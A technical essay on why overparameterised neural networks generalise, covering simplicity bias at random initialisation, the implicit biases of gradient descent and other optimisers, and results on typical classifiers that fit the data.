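A network can have a simplicity bias but generalise for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that earlier work couldn't rule this out, because it had no good way to change the bias and observe the effect. They found one by replacing ReLU units with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Raising the typical size of the random weights in a deep tanh network weakens its preference for simple functions. The network enters what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs often get unrelated outputs.

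How strong the bias needs to be depends on how far complex functions outnumber simple ones. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about as likely to have low complexity as high complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind in a ten-layer tanh network with seven binary inputs, when the weights had a standard deviation of 1. The frequencies from the earlier ReLU experiment are consistent with this. By the 1/(88.7r) formula, the ten billion most common functions account for about 27% of the draws, and numbering them takes 33 bits, which is 26% of the 128 bits needed to number every function.

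The cancellation matters because the data rule out functions but leave the relative prior mass of the rest unchanged. Suppose the intended function has a complexity of 20 bits. Under a prior of 2⁻ᴷ its mass is about 10⁻⁶. After 64 examples, the functions that match the labels only by luck have a total mass of about 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so the intended function easily outweighs them. If all 2¹²⁸ functions had equal weight, the intended function's mass would be 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and the lucky ones would far outweigh it. Haussler and colleagues likewise weighed the number of hypotheses against the penalty from the data, but here complexity determines each hypothesis's prior mass.

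A slightly weaker bias can fail to offset the larger number of complex functions. If probability fell as 2 to the power −0.9K, a function 100 bits more complex than another would be 2⁹⁰ times less likely, but all the functions at its level of complexity would together be about 1,000 times more likely than all those at the simpler level. Something similar happened when Mingard and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the weights to 8. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, yet nearly all random draws were complex.

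They then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starting points. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias had a much higher error and usually found functions more complex than the target. The network with the stronger bias usually found functions simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data performed at chance on every target.

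The size of the initial weights also affects how training proceeds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the prior. In a second test, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by (1 − error)ᵐ, the chance that a function fits all m training examples, taking the error from the few most accurate functions at that level. This is essentially the weighting that Schwartz and colleagues used in 1990. The prediction doesn't depend on gradient descent, but it reproduced the main features of the complexity distribution of the trained networks, for both weight sizes and for several targets and training set sizes. The prior therefore seems to account for most of the difference in this small system.

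Another experiment showed why high capacity need not be harmful. Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit, then raised the limit. Once the limit passed the target's complexity, the uniform learner's error grew in proportion to the limit. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because the network rarely learned the more complex functions that were newly allowed.

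For MNIST and CIFAR-10 the evidence is less direct. Fully connected tanh networks generalised worse as their initial weights grew, and worse still when they were deeper. Depth, like larger weights, pushes these networks towards chaos. On MNIST, larger weights also made random networks produce more complex labellings. These systems were too large for Mingard and colleagues to calculate how probable each function was given the training data, so they could show only that the pattern resembled that of the small network.

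Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks with such high capacity generalise at all, and treat the further gains from better architectures and training as a separate question. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, those gains account for the whole difference between 52% and 86% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A general preference for low complexity doesn't explain why a convolutional network is so much better on images than a fully connected one.

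The bias also depends on the activation function. Teney and colleagues examined random networks in *Neural Redshift* (2024). Their 2025 follow-up, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn discuss, traced the simplicity bias to ReLUs. Mingard and colleagues found a similar prior in a tanh network with small weights, which suggests that ReLUs are not the only source. Both findings are evidence against treating the bias as a property of neural networks in general.

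### Whether real tasks are simple

A preference for simple functions helps only if the intended function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network on targets chosen uniformly from all possible functions, its error on the unseen inputs was at least as high as that of a learner with no bias. The explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect that the tasks people set are simple.

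Learning from part of a dataset can work only if something connects that part to the rest, and physics supplies many such connections. Forces act locally, the same laws hold everywhere, and large structures consist of smaller ones. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued in 2017 that, for reasons like these, low-degree polynomials describe the physics behind most large-scale quantities of interest. A few examples are enough to determine such a polynomial. One explanation for why physics has these properties is that people are themselves stable large-scale patterns, so a universe without such patterns would contain nobody to set a learning task.

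People also select what to predict, and the quantities they bother to label are likely to vary regularly with other quantities they record. Air pressure, for example, can kill us and is easy to work out from other measurements, because both our bodies and our instruments depend on averaged properties of matter. An electron's exact position is very hard to track, but it almost never decides whether someone lives or dies. A being that depended on different properties of matter might care about other variables and find ours random.

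This is a good reason to expect some regularity, but it doesn't show that the regularities people notice are the ones that random weights favour, which the explanation requires. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the broader claim that the world is simple. They find such a general claim hard to believe, and they point out that if we infer the world's simplicity from the success of machine learning, we can't then use it to explain that success. They discuss two more modest alternatives. Some of the simplicity may come from how people collect and organise data, or the right assumptions may differ between domains.

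Some evidence supports the domain-by-domain view. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks are close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data, such as spreadsheets. This view is also the easier one to test, because researchers can estimate P(U) for a particular dataset and architecture without deciding whether the world as a whole is simple.

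*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems should be distrusted. Abilities such as vision took millions of years to evolve, and engineers have struggled for decades to reproduce them, so a trivial solution that appears to work probably relies on a superficial feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data. Such a solution may do well on held-out data from the same source but fail in use. This is compatible with the results above, which concern new inputs from the training distribution. A bias towards simplicity could still favour a member of the version space that is wrong on other inputs.

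### What counts as simple

Kolmogorov complexity and Lempel-Ziv complexity don't always track how easily networks learn a function. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program produces it, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor can't distinguish it from random data, and Valle Pérez and colleagues don't expect networks to predict it. Conversely, their small network generalised well on some non-random functions that had the highest Lempel-Ziv scores.

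The size of the weight vector, another common measure, doesn't reliably predict generalisation either. Zhang and colleagues fit MNIST with a linear method that selects the smallest weight vector consistent with the data. Passing the images through a wavelet filter beforehand reduced the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but increased the size of the weight vector from about 220 to 390.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think a better measure of simplicity would not solve the problem. A function's description length depends on the encoding, as in the oatmeal example, and parameter counts can also mislead. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable parameter, α, but as a class they have infinite VC dimension. Classical theory avoids the difficulty because its theorems concern the capacity of a class, and they hold even if every function in the class is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of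 no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation. They argue that calling a substantial assumption about the task "simplicity" makes it look like a familiar principle of method.

Andrew Gordon Wilson holds in *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (2025), as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, that a model will fit noise and still generalise if it is flexible, has to fit the data, and prefers simpler solutions among those that do. Neural networks are not the only such models, since Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes in 2020. Wilson also relies on an older kind of guarantee, the description-length bound that Goldblum and colleagues used.

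Wilson's mathematical case is strong. PAC-Bayes theory predates the random-label experiment by almost two decades, and it never required a function class of low capacity. But its bounds hold for any prior fixed before seeing the data, including one that favours functions most people would call random. The bounds guarantee good generalisation when the prior gives enough mass to functions that fit the data, but they don't establish whether a particular prior will do so.

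For neural networks that is an empirical question, and the objection about encodings is less damaging here because the architecture and the distribution of weights already define a code. In this code f has length log₂(1/P(f)), so nobody has to choose a compressor, and random weights favour simple functions by definition. The substantive claim is that the labels in real datasets have short codes, which P(U) measures directly. The correlation with Lempel-Ziv complexity roughly indicates which other labels would also have short codes.

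## Which solution gradient descent picks, 2017 to 2026

The PAC-Bayes bound applies to weights drawn at random from those that fit the data, but developers train networks with gradient descent. Whether the two methods produce similar networks depends partly on the initial weights, as an example with one equation and two unknowns shows.

Suppose a model with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs 1 and 2 and the target 5. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can move the weights only parallel to that vector. If it starts from (0, 0), it reaches (1, 2), the shortest weight vector on the line, but if it starts from (4, 3), it reaches (3, 1).

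Any starting point is the sum of a multiple of (1, 2) and a multiple of (2, −1). Gradient descent adjusts the multiple of (1, 2) until the example fits, but never changes the multiple of (2, −1), because the example contains no information about it.

If both starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation, the multiples of (1, 2) and (2, −1) are independent, so conditioning on a fit doesn't change the distribution of the multiple of (2, −1). Guess and check therefore returns (1, 2) plus a random multiple of (2, −1), and gradient descent returns solutions with the same distribution. Matthews and colleagues proved in 2017 that the two distributions match for linear models in general. Drawing random starting weights and then running gradient descent is called sample-then-optimise. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022)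 adds that a finite number of finite steps may stop short of the exact optimum. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), the approximation may be very crude for neural networks.

Gradient descent can do better than a typical solution if it starts from smaller weights. Suppose guess and check draws weights with a standard deviation of 1, and gradient descent draws its starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the intended weights are (1, 2), the average squared distance from them is 1 for guess and check and 0.01 for gradient descent. If the intended weights are (5, 0), the averages are 21 and 20.01. The smaller start lowers the average by 0.99 in both cases, but that is most of the average only when the intended solution is close to the shortest one.

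In this linear model, guess and check would do equally well with a standard deviation of 0.1, but that isn't always true of classifiers. In a ReLU network without added constants, shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change any of the predicted labels. The scale of the weights therefore doesn't affect which classifiers guess and check returns, though it can affect which solution gradient descent reaches.

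### The largest margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero, such as the logistic loss. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, this loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's output multiplied by the true label. If a linear classifier gets every training label right, multiplying its weights by ten lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, but the predicted labels depend only on their direction.

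Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the classifier with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example. For almost every dataset that a linear classifier can fit, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a bounded remainder,

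where ŵ points in the largest-margin direction. The starting point affects only the remainder, which becomes negligible as log t grows. With this loss, then, the starting point eventually stops mattering, provided the steps are small enough for training to converge.

The result depends on how quickly the loss flattens. An example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to e^(−u). If two examples of similar size have u = 10 and u = 12, the one nearer the boundary pulls about 7 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, u is 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. Eventually almost all the pull comes from the examples nearest the boundary, and this moves the boundary as far from them as possible. Losses that flatten more slowly, such as those that fall as a power of u, don't lead to the largest margin.

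The largest-margin classifier can be better than a typical classifier that fits the data. With two weights and inputs of equal length, the directions that fit the data form an arc, and the largest-margin direction is its midpoint. If the intended direction is equally likely to be anywhere on the arc, it is on average a quarter of the arc away from the midpoint and a third of the arc away from a random draw. If error is proportional to this angle, as it is when inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, gradient descent, which picks the midpoint, has on average a quarter less error than a random draw.

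Gradient descent converges very slowly to the largest-margin direction. After t steps, the loss has shrunk like 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the largest-margin one has shrunk only like 1/log t. Halving the gap that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. Ji and Telgarsky later got the gap to shrink like 1/t by using more aggressive step sizes, according to *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020).

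Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and tracked its performance on held-out images:

| Epoch | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The held-out loss rose while the error fell, which fits the theory. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident about all its answers, including the wrong ones, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A developer who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have got a less accurate network. But most of the improvement came while the network was still making training errors. The next 3,600 epochs reduced the held-out error by only 0.2 percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy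 much.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the theorem can explain generalisation when inputs have more dimensions than there are examples. Infinitely many directions then fit the data, but standard bounds guarantee low error for classifiers with a large margin. The explanation still depends on the task, because gradient descent also finds the largest margin available for random labels.

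For deep networks the theory is less complete. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports a proof that the same bias holds for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers a ReLU network only if a single layer is being trained and the units have stopped switching on and off. Later work extended the analysis to deep ReLU networks, but with the margin measured relative to the combined size of all the weights. Soudry and colleagues point out that it is generally unclear what a preference for small weights implies about the function a nonlinear network computes, and that many different solutions may share the largest margin.

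### Low rank from a small start

Gradient descent can reach different solutions in two models that can represent exactly the same functions. Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 2 and a missing entry in its second. If the weights are the four entries, gradient descent from zero leaves the missing entry at 0, because the training error doesn't depend on it. If the table is instead the product of two matrices whose entries are the weights, gradient descent from a start very close to zero fills in about 4, which makes the second row twice the first.

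With 4 in the gap, the table has *rank* one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. A matrix of rank five is a sum of five such products. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested this preference on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank five and ten. They revealed some entries and trained products of two, three or four matrices to reproduce them. Every factor was 100 by 100, so the products could represent a matrix of any rank. With few entries revealed, products of three or four matrices recovered the hidden entries much more accurately than products of two. With more entries revealed, all three kinds of product did well.

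Singular values measure the strength of each row-and-column pattern in a matrix. Arora and colleagues showed that, in a product of N matrices, a singular value of size s grows at a rate proportional to s to the power 2 − 2/N. If one singular value is ten times another and the loss is equally sensitive to both, the larger grows 10 times as fast with two matrices, about 22 times as fast with three and about 32 times as fast with four. When all the singular values start small, a few strong patterns can therefore fit the data before the rest have grown noticeably. With a single matrix the exponent is zero, so a singular value's size does not affect how fast it grows.

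In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a product of two matrices minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In the small table, minimising the nuclear norm gives a different answer from minimising the rank. Filling in 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, 4, but a rank of two. Filling in 4 lowers the rank to one but raises the nuclear norm to 5. Arora and colleagues found that gradient descent approached the smallest nuclear norm when they revealed plenty of entries. With few entries, it favoured lower rank instead, and this preference was stronger in products of more matrices.

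Gunasekar and colleagues had proved their conjecture for the case where the matrices that describe the measurements commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps, a starting point that shrinks towards zero, and convergence to a solution that fits the measurements. Arora and colleagues extended the proof to products of any depth and found that gradient descent still minimises the nuclear norm in this case. Because depth did matter in their experiments, they concluded that the commuting case does not represent the general one well, and that there may be no simple norm that describes the bias.

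In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) showed that, under some further assumptions, gradient descent on two factors starting from vanishingly small values is equivalent to a greedy procedure that begins with low rank and raises the rank only if it still can't fit the data. They used this equivalence to construct counter-examples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. With more than two factors, the starting values don't need to be nearly as small for the preference for low rank to appear.

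All these models are linear, so the proofs don't cover ReLU networks. The proofs also don't show whether random factors that fit the data would have low rank. Alexander and colleagues later studied this question using guess and check.

### A million trained networks

For practical nonlinear networks, researchers have had to compare training with random draws by experiment. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probability that training from a random start would end at each function with that function's *Bayesian posterior probability*, which here is the probability that guess and check would return it.

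Their main experiment used a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained a million networks, stopping each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. Guess and check would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, the infinitely wide version of the network.

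The two methods agreed closely. The same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both, and the probabilities the two methods gave a function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The trained networks had an average test error of 1.88%, compared with 1.61% for the Gaussian process, so training did slightly worse than the estimated typical solution.

The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is approximately the product of the probabilities of its labels on each image. Both methods label most images correctly almost every time, so to agree on the most probable functions they mainly need to make errors on the same few images. Five such images are enough to produce 32 functions. The agreement is still evidence of a shared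 bias, but more about a few images than about a vast space of functions.

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for a small set of radar measurements. The correlations also held for several variants of stochastic gradient descent, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They concluded that the prior is the main reason networks generalise at all, while the training method makes a smaller difference.

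Those smaller differences can matter in practice. When Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with Adam and a different loss, increasing the batch size (the number of examples per step) from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The match with the Gaussian process also became much weaker when they randomised 20% of the training labels. Trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process, and only about a quarter of them computed a function that appeared among the Gaussian process's draws. The researchers attribute this weaker match to a weaker preference for particular functions when the labels are noisy, which allows other influences on training to have more effect.

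One objection is that they compared real networks with infinitely wide ones. They replied that their layers were wide relative to the input, and that earlier studies had found that Gaussian processes accurately approximate the prior for finite-width networks. They also noted that adding weights usually has little effect on generalisation once a network can fit the data.

This answers only part of the objection. An accurate prior doesn't guarantee an accurate posterior, because fitting 10,000 labels is extremely rare under the prior, and small errors could matter a great deal for such a rare event. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences in 2020 when they used sampling to approximate the posterior of finite networks. Infinite width may also remove an important ability, learning features from the data. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard,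 told the magazine Communications of the ACM that neural networks do this but kernel machines, the family that includes these Gaussian processes, do not.

Theory gives some reason to expect a match in very wide networks. Their weights barely move during training and their outputs depend almost linearly on those weights, so the argument from the two-unknown equation applies here too. Mingard and colleagues also tested this idealised version of gradient descent. Even in ten million draws, it missed functions that about a third of the trained networks had learned, which suggests that real training differs from the idealised version.

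### Training without gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Many researchers credited this noise with steering networks towards solutions that generalise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed it by computing every step from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A standard ResNet-18 trained this way reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong baseline trained with small batches. Both methods used random data augmentation, but accuracy was still above 95% without it, when the training steps had no randomness at all.

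Simply switching to full batches didn't work. With default settings, the network neither fit the training data well nor generalised well. Geiping and colleagues needed more steps, a strict limit on the size of each gradient, and an extra penalty. The penalty came from earlier work showing that, for small steps, stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately as if it were minimising

loss + (step size / 4) × the average over batches of (gradient length)².

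The extra term favours weights at which every batch has a small gradient. Small batches produce this preference automatically, and Geiping and colleagues added it by hand. Their experiment therefore shows that randomness isn't necessary, but the preference that randomness creates may still matter.

### Other optimisers

A different training algorithm can pick a different solution even in the two-unknown example. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so the division makes both steps equal. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is always w₂. If the step size shrinks enough for each method to settle, the results from a zero start are:

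| Method | Solution | What it minimises among solutions that fit | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Sum of squared weights | 1 |
| Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute weight | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute weights | 0 |

Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one. It doesn't change gradient descent's answer here, because every step still points along (1, 2).

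Classifiers show the same pattern. On a small two-dimensional dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam had not reached the ordinary largest-margin solution after two million epochs, although gradient descent had approached it. Gunasekar and colleagues showed in 2018 that each way of measuring the length of a step leads steepest descent to a particular solution. They also found that the final direction of Adagrad, a relative of Adam, can depend on the starting point and the step size.

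Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, works on whole weight matrices. It replaces each update with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but equal singular values. Suppose w₁ and w₂ in the same equation are the diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives singular values of 1 and 2, while an exact version of Muon makes both 5/3. Equal singular values are the opposite of low rank, so the low-rank bias of gradient descent may not carry over to networks trained with Muon.

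These differences make it harder to find one rule that explains why trained networks generalise. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that attempts to formally characterise an implicit bias that would explain this had failed, and that there may be nothing to find. The results for linear models support a narrower doubt. They identify biases, but the preferred solution changes with the loss, the way the weights combine, the optimiser and sometimes the starting point. In the same article, Andrea Montanari of Stanford said that training settles on a solution near its random starting point, and that how simple that solution is depends on where training starts.

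## Proofs about the typical fitting solution, 2020 to 2026

The typical fitting solution doesn't depend on the loss, the optimiser or the step size, which makes it in some ways easier to analyse than the solution that training produces. The physicists calculated its error mainly for perceptrons with more examples than weights. Since 2020, several groups have studied models with more weights than examples, some by sampling and some by proof.

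### Sampling the version space

A linear classifier for images is a perceptron with one weight per pixel and a cutoff of zero. Each training example rules out half of the weight space, and the weights that fit every example form a cone. With a few hundred examples, guessing weights and checking them would take far too long to find any in this cone.

Theisen and colleagues instead used LIN-ESS, an algorithm that Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig published in 2020. It starts from weights that fit the training data, draws a random vector, and finds the ellipse that passes through both. It then finds the parts of the ellipse that satisfy every constraint and jumps to a random point on them. Every step lands on another fitting classifier, but neighbouring samples resemble each other. Theisen and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 samples and then kept every tenth until they had 10,000 classifiers,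 which they tested on 5,000 images. Their prior was uniform over all directions in weight space.

Nearly all the classifiers that fit 350 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 had at least 95% test accuracy. Among classifiers that fit 350 Fashion-MNIST images of shirts and trousers, about 60% reached 95% and nearly all reached 92%.

Some classifiers that fit the digit training data do very badly on new digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so many different classifiers fit the 350 training examples. Theisen and colleagues added 433 artificial examples, made by combining the training images with their signs reversed, and used gradient descent to fit the enlarged set. The resulting classifiers still fit the original 350 images but got nearly every test image wrong. A guarantee that covers even the worst classifier that fits the data is therefore useless here, although a classifier drawn at random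 from those that fit would almost never be this bad.

They repeated the sampling for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, fixing the first layer at random values and sampling only the last. As they added hidden units and examples in proportion, the test errors clustered more tightly around one value. They conjectured that this happens in general, so that R(e), the share of the version space with error at most e, jumps from 0 to 1 at one error level.

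They could prove something like this for one simplified kind of data. Suppose that every example has length one, and multiply it by its label, 1 or −1. The theorem assumes that any two of the resulting vectors, including those from the test set, have the same positive inner product ρ. A random classifier's score on an example is then the sum of two Gaussian parts, one that it shares across all examples and one particular to that example. A positive score is correct. Fitting many examples selects classifiers with a large shared part, and these also tend to classify new examples correctly. With n examples, their average error is about

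(1 − ρ)/(nρ).

With ρ = 1/2, every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally common under the prior. The formula then gives an error of 1/n, close to the exact 1/(n + 2) from the earlier physics calculation. As n grows, the errors approach zero, but their spread doesn't shrink relative to their average. However large n is, about 5% of the fitting classifiers have more than three times the average error.

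### When good classifiers are rare

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, proved the conjecture for two kinds of data when there are few examples per dimension, but found that the common error level can be poor. The first kind is a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. Examples with label 1 centre on a point at distance √λ from the origin in some true direction, and examples with label −1 centre on the opposite point. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and the signal-to-noise ratio λ stays fixed as d grows. In the second kind, the inputs are pure Gaussian noise, and an input's position along the true direction sets the probability of each label.

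They measure a classifier by its *overlap* x with the true direction, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. An overlap of 1 means the classifier matches the true direction exactly, and at 0 it does no better than guessing. In the mixture, the test error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −x√λ. If λ = 1, the error is 46% at an overlap of 0.1, 38% at 0.3 and 16% at 1.

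Their theorem is a *large-deviation* statement, meaning that it describes how fast the probability of an unusual result shrinks as d grows. The share of fitting classifiers with overlap near x is roughly

exp(−d × I(x)),

where I(x) is zero at a single typical overlap x* and positive elsewhere. If I(x) is 0.01 for some other overlap and d is 3,000, only about one fitting classifier in 10¹³ has that overlap. The theorem requires the number of examples per dimension, α = n/d, to be below a threshold that depends on λ. Chen and El Alaoui prove that a suitable threshold exists but don't give its numerical value. If they require the classifier to fit with a positive margin, the threshold depends on the margin too.

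The function I weighs volume against data, as the physicists' calculations do. The volume of directions with overlap x is roughly proportional to (1 − x²) to the power d/2, so most directions have an overlap near zero, but those with a larger overlap fit the examples better. Both effects are exponential in d, so even a slight advantage for one overlap becomes overwhelming in high dimensions.

The difficult part of the proof is calculating how much volume each new example removes, because this depends on how similar the remaining classifiers are. Chen and El Alaoui adapted methods Michel Talagrand developed to prove Gardner's formula for the perceptron. They first calculated the remaining volume using a smooth penalty in place of the strict requirement to fit each example. Then they restored the requirements one at a time and showed that the logarithm of the volume barely changed.

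For λ = 1, 3,000 dimensions and 300 examples, their equations give a typical overlap of about 0.07, which means a test error of about 47%. Simply multiplying each example by its label and averaging gives a better direction, with an overlap of about 0.30 and an error of about 38%. This direction also usually fits all 300 examples, and it is the best estimate of the true direction for this mixture if every direction is equally likely beforehand.

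A typical fitting classifier has an overlap of only about 0.24 with that average, because fitting the examples requires only moderate alignment with it. The average has an overlap of 0.30 with the true direction, so the typical classifier's overlap with the true direction is about 0.24 × 0.30, or 0.07. The rest of the typical classifier's weight vector points in directions about which 300 examples provide little information. When α is small, the average's overlap with the true direction grows like √α and the typical classifier's grows like α. With a hundredth of the data, the average would lose about 90% of its overlap and the typical classifier about 99%.

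Chen and El Alaoui simulated two practical methods with λ = 1, d = 3,000 and between 0.01 and 1 examples per dimension. One was gradient descent on the logistic loss. The other, which they call a linear program, searches for the fitting classifier most closely aligned with the average. Both clearly beat the typical fitting classifier in both data models at every ratio they tried. Because almost all fitting classifiers have close to the typical overlap, only an exponentially small share do as well as either method.

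The comparison with gradient descent rests on simulations, and the theorem may not cover the largest values of α used in them. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou showed theoretically in 2024 that the linear program's overlap grows like √α in the second data model, in the limit where the method is allowed to misclassify training examples by a wide margin. More data closes the gap, because the version space shrinks and its members become more alike.

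In this example, the version space has a good centre, though nearly all its members are poor. According to the same equations, averaging many random fitting classifiers would give a direction with an overlap of about 0.30. A single draw from the exact Bayesian posterior, which uses the true model of the noise, has an overlap of only 0.09. The typical classifier is therefore weak mostly because it is a single random draw. Gradient descent avoids much of this randomness, as it did in the example where the largest-margin direction was the midpoint of an arc.

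These results are compatible with the theorem of Theisen and colleagues, which applies when the signal is strong. The theorem requires that, once each example is multiplied by its label, the inner products between examples are nearly equal. In the mixture with λ = 1 and d = 3,000, the signal adds 1 to each inner product, but the noise typically adds or subtracts about 55, so they are far from equal. They become nearly equal only if the distance between the two classes grows with the dimension, and in that case Chen and El Alaoui also find that the typical classifier is good.

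The two groups also mean different things by "good". Theisen and colleagues compare the typical error with the worst possible error, while Chen and El Alaoui compare it with the error that fast algorithms achieve. The digits 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, so the typical classifier may do well on them but poorly on a harder task.

### A small network inside a large one

Many weight settings of a deep network compute the same function, which can give simple functions a large share of the prior. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) used this to prove a bound on the number of examples that guess and check needs. They assume that a small *teacher* network computes the correct label for every input, and that guess and check draws the weights of a larger *student* network. Let p be the probability that a random student matches the teacher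 on every input the data distribution can produce. The bound grows with log(1/p), however many weights the student has.

To see why, suppose we list the random students in the order guess and check tries them, before collecting any data. A copy of the teacher usually appears among the first 1/p or so. The teacher fits every training set, so guess and check never goes past this copy. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p hypotheses that doesn't depend on the training data.

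The classical bound for a finite list then applies. The chance that any hypothesis on the list with an error above e fits N independent examples is at most exp(−eN)/p. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)]/e.

For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an error of 5% and 99% confidence, this is (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,480 examples. The full theorem also allows for the chance that the teacher's copy appears unusually late by replacing ln(1/δ) with 3 ln(2/δ), which raises the requirement to about 1,700.

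This is close to the PAC-Bayes bound, which uses the prior mass of the whole version space. That mass is at least p, because the version space includes the teacher's function. The PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error over the version space, whereas Buzaglo and colleagues limit the error of a single draw. They also show that solutions that fit the training data but have high error become exponentially rare as the number of examples grows. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 3,000 examples, it is almost certain that less than three millionths of the version space has an error of 5% or more.

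The remaining task is to show that p isn't too small. Suppose that each weight takes one of Q possible values, including zero, with equal probability. To copy the teacher, the student needs the right weights in a few of its units, and the other units must not affect the output. If each unit has its own scale factor, setting that factor and an added constant to zero switches the unit off. All the weights leading into it can then take any value. Counting only the values that must be right gives

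ln(1/p) ≤ ln Q × (weights in the teacher + 2 × units in the student).

Here, "weights" means connections between units, and the teacher and student have the same number of layers. Each unit must also output zero when its input is zero, as ReLUs do.

For example, take a teacher with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output, and a student with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. If each weight has four possible values, the following numbers of examples are enough for an error of 5% with 99% confidence:

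| Method of counting | Values that must be right | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All the student's weights | about 1.1 million | about 31 million |
| Copy of the teacher, no scale factors | 12,021 | about 334,000 |
| Copy of the teacher, with scale factors | 5,112 | about 142,000 |

The bound is useful with scale factors, even though the student has about eight times as many weights as examples. If there are no scale factors, every connection from a surplus unit to a teacher unit must be zero, so more of the weights have to be right.

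Buzaglo and colleagues compare this redundancy to a computer language in which everything after the word END is ignored. If programs are random strings of a fixed length, a given program that ends after 20 bits accounts for at least 2⁻²⁰ of the strings, because the remaining bits can be anything. If the language instead allowed only programs that stop at END, and gave each one equal probability, a short program would be no more likely than a long one. The result for networks therefore depends both on drawing the weights uniformly and on how weights map to functions.

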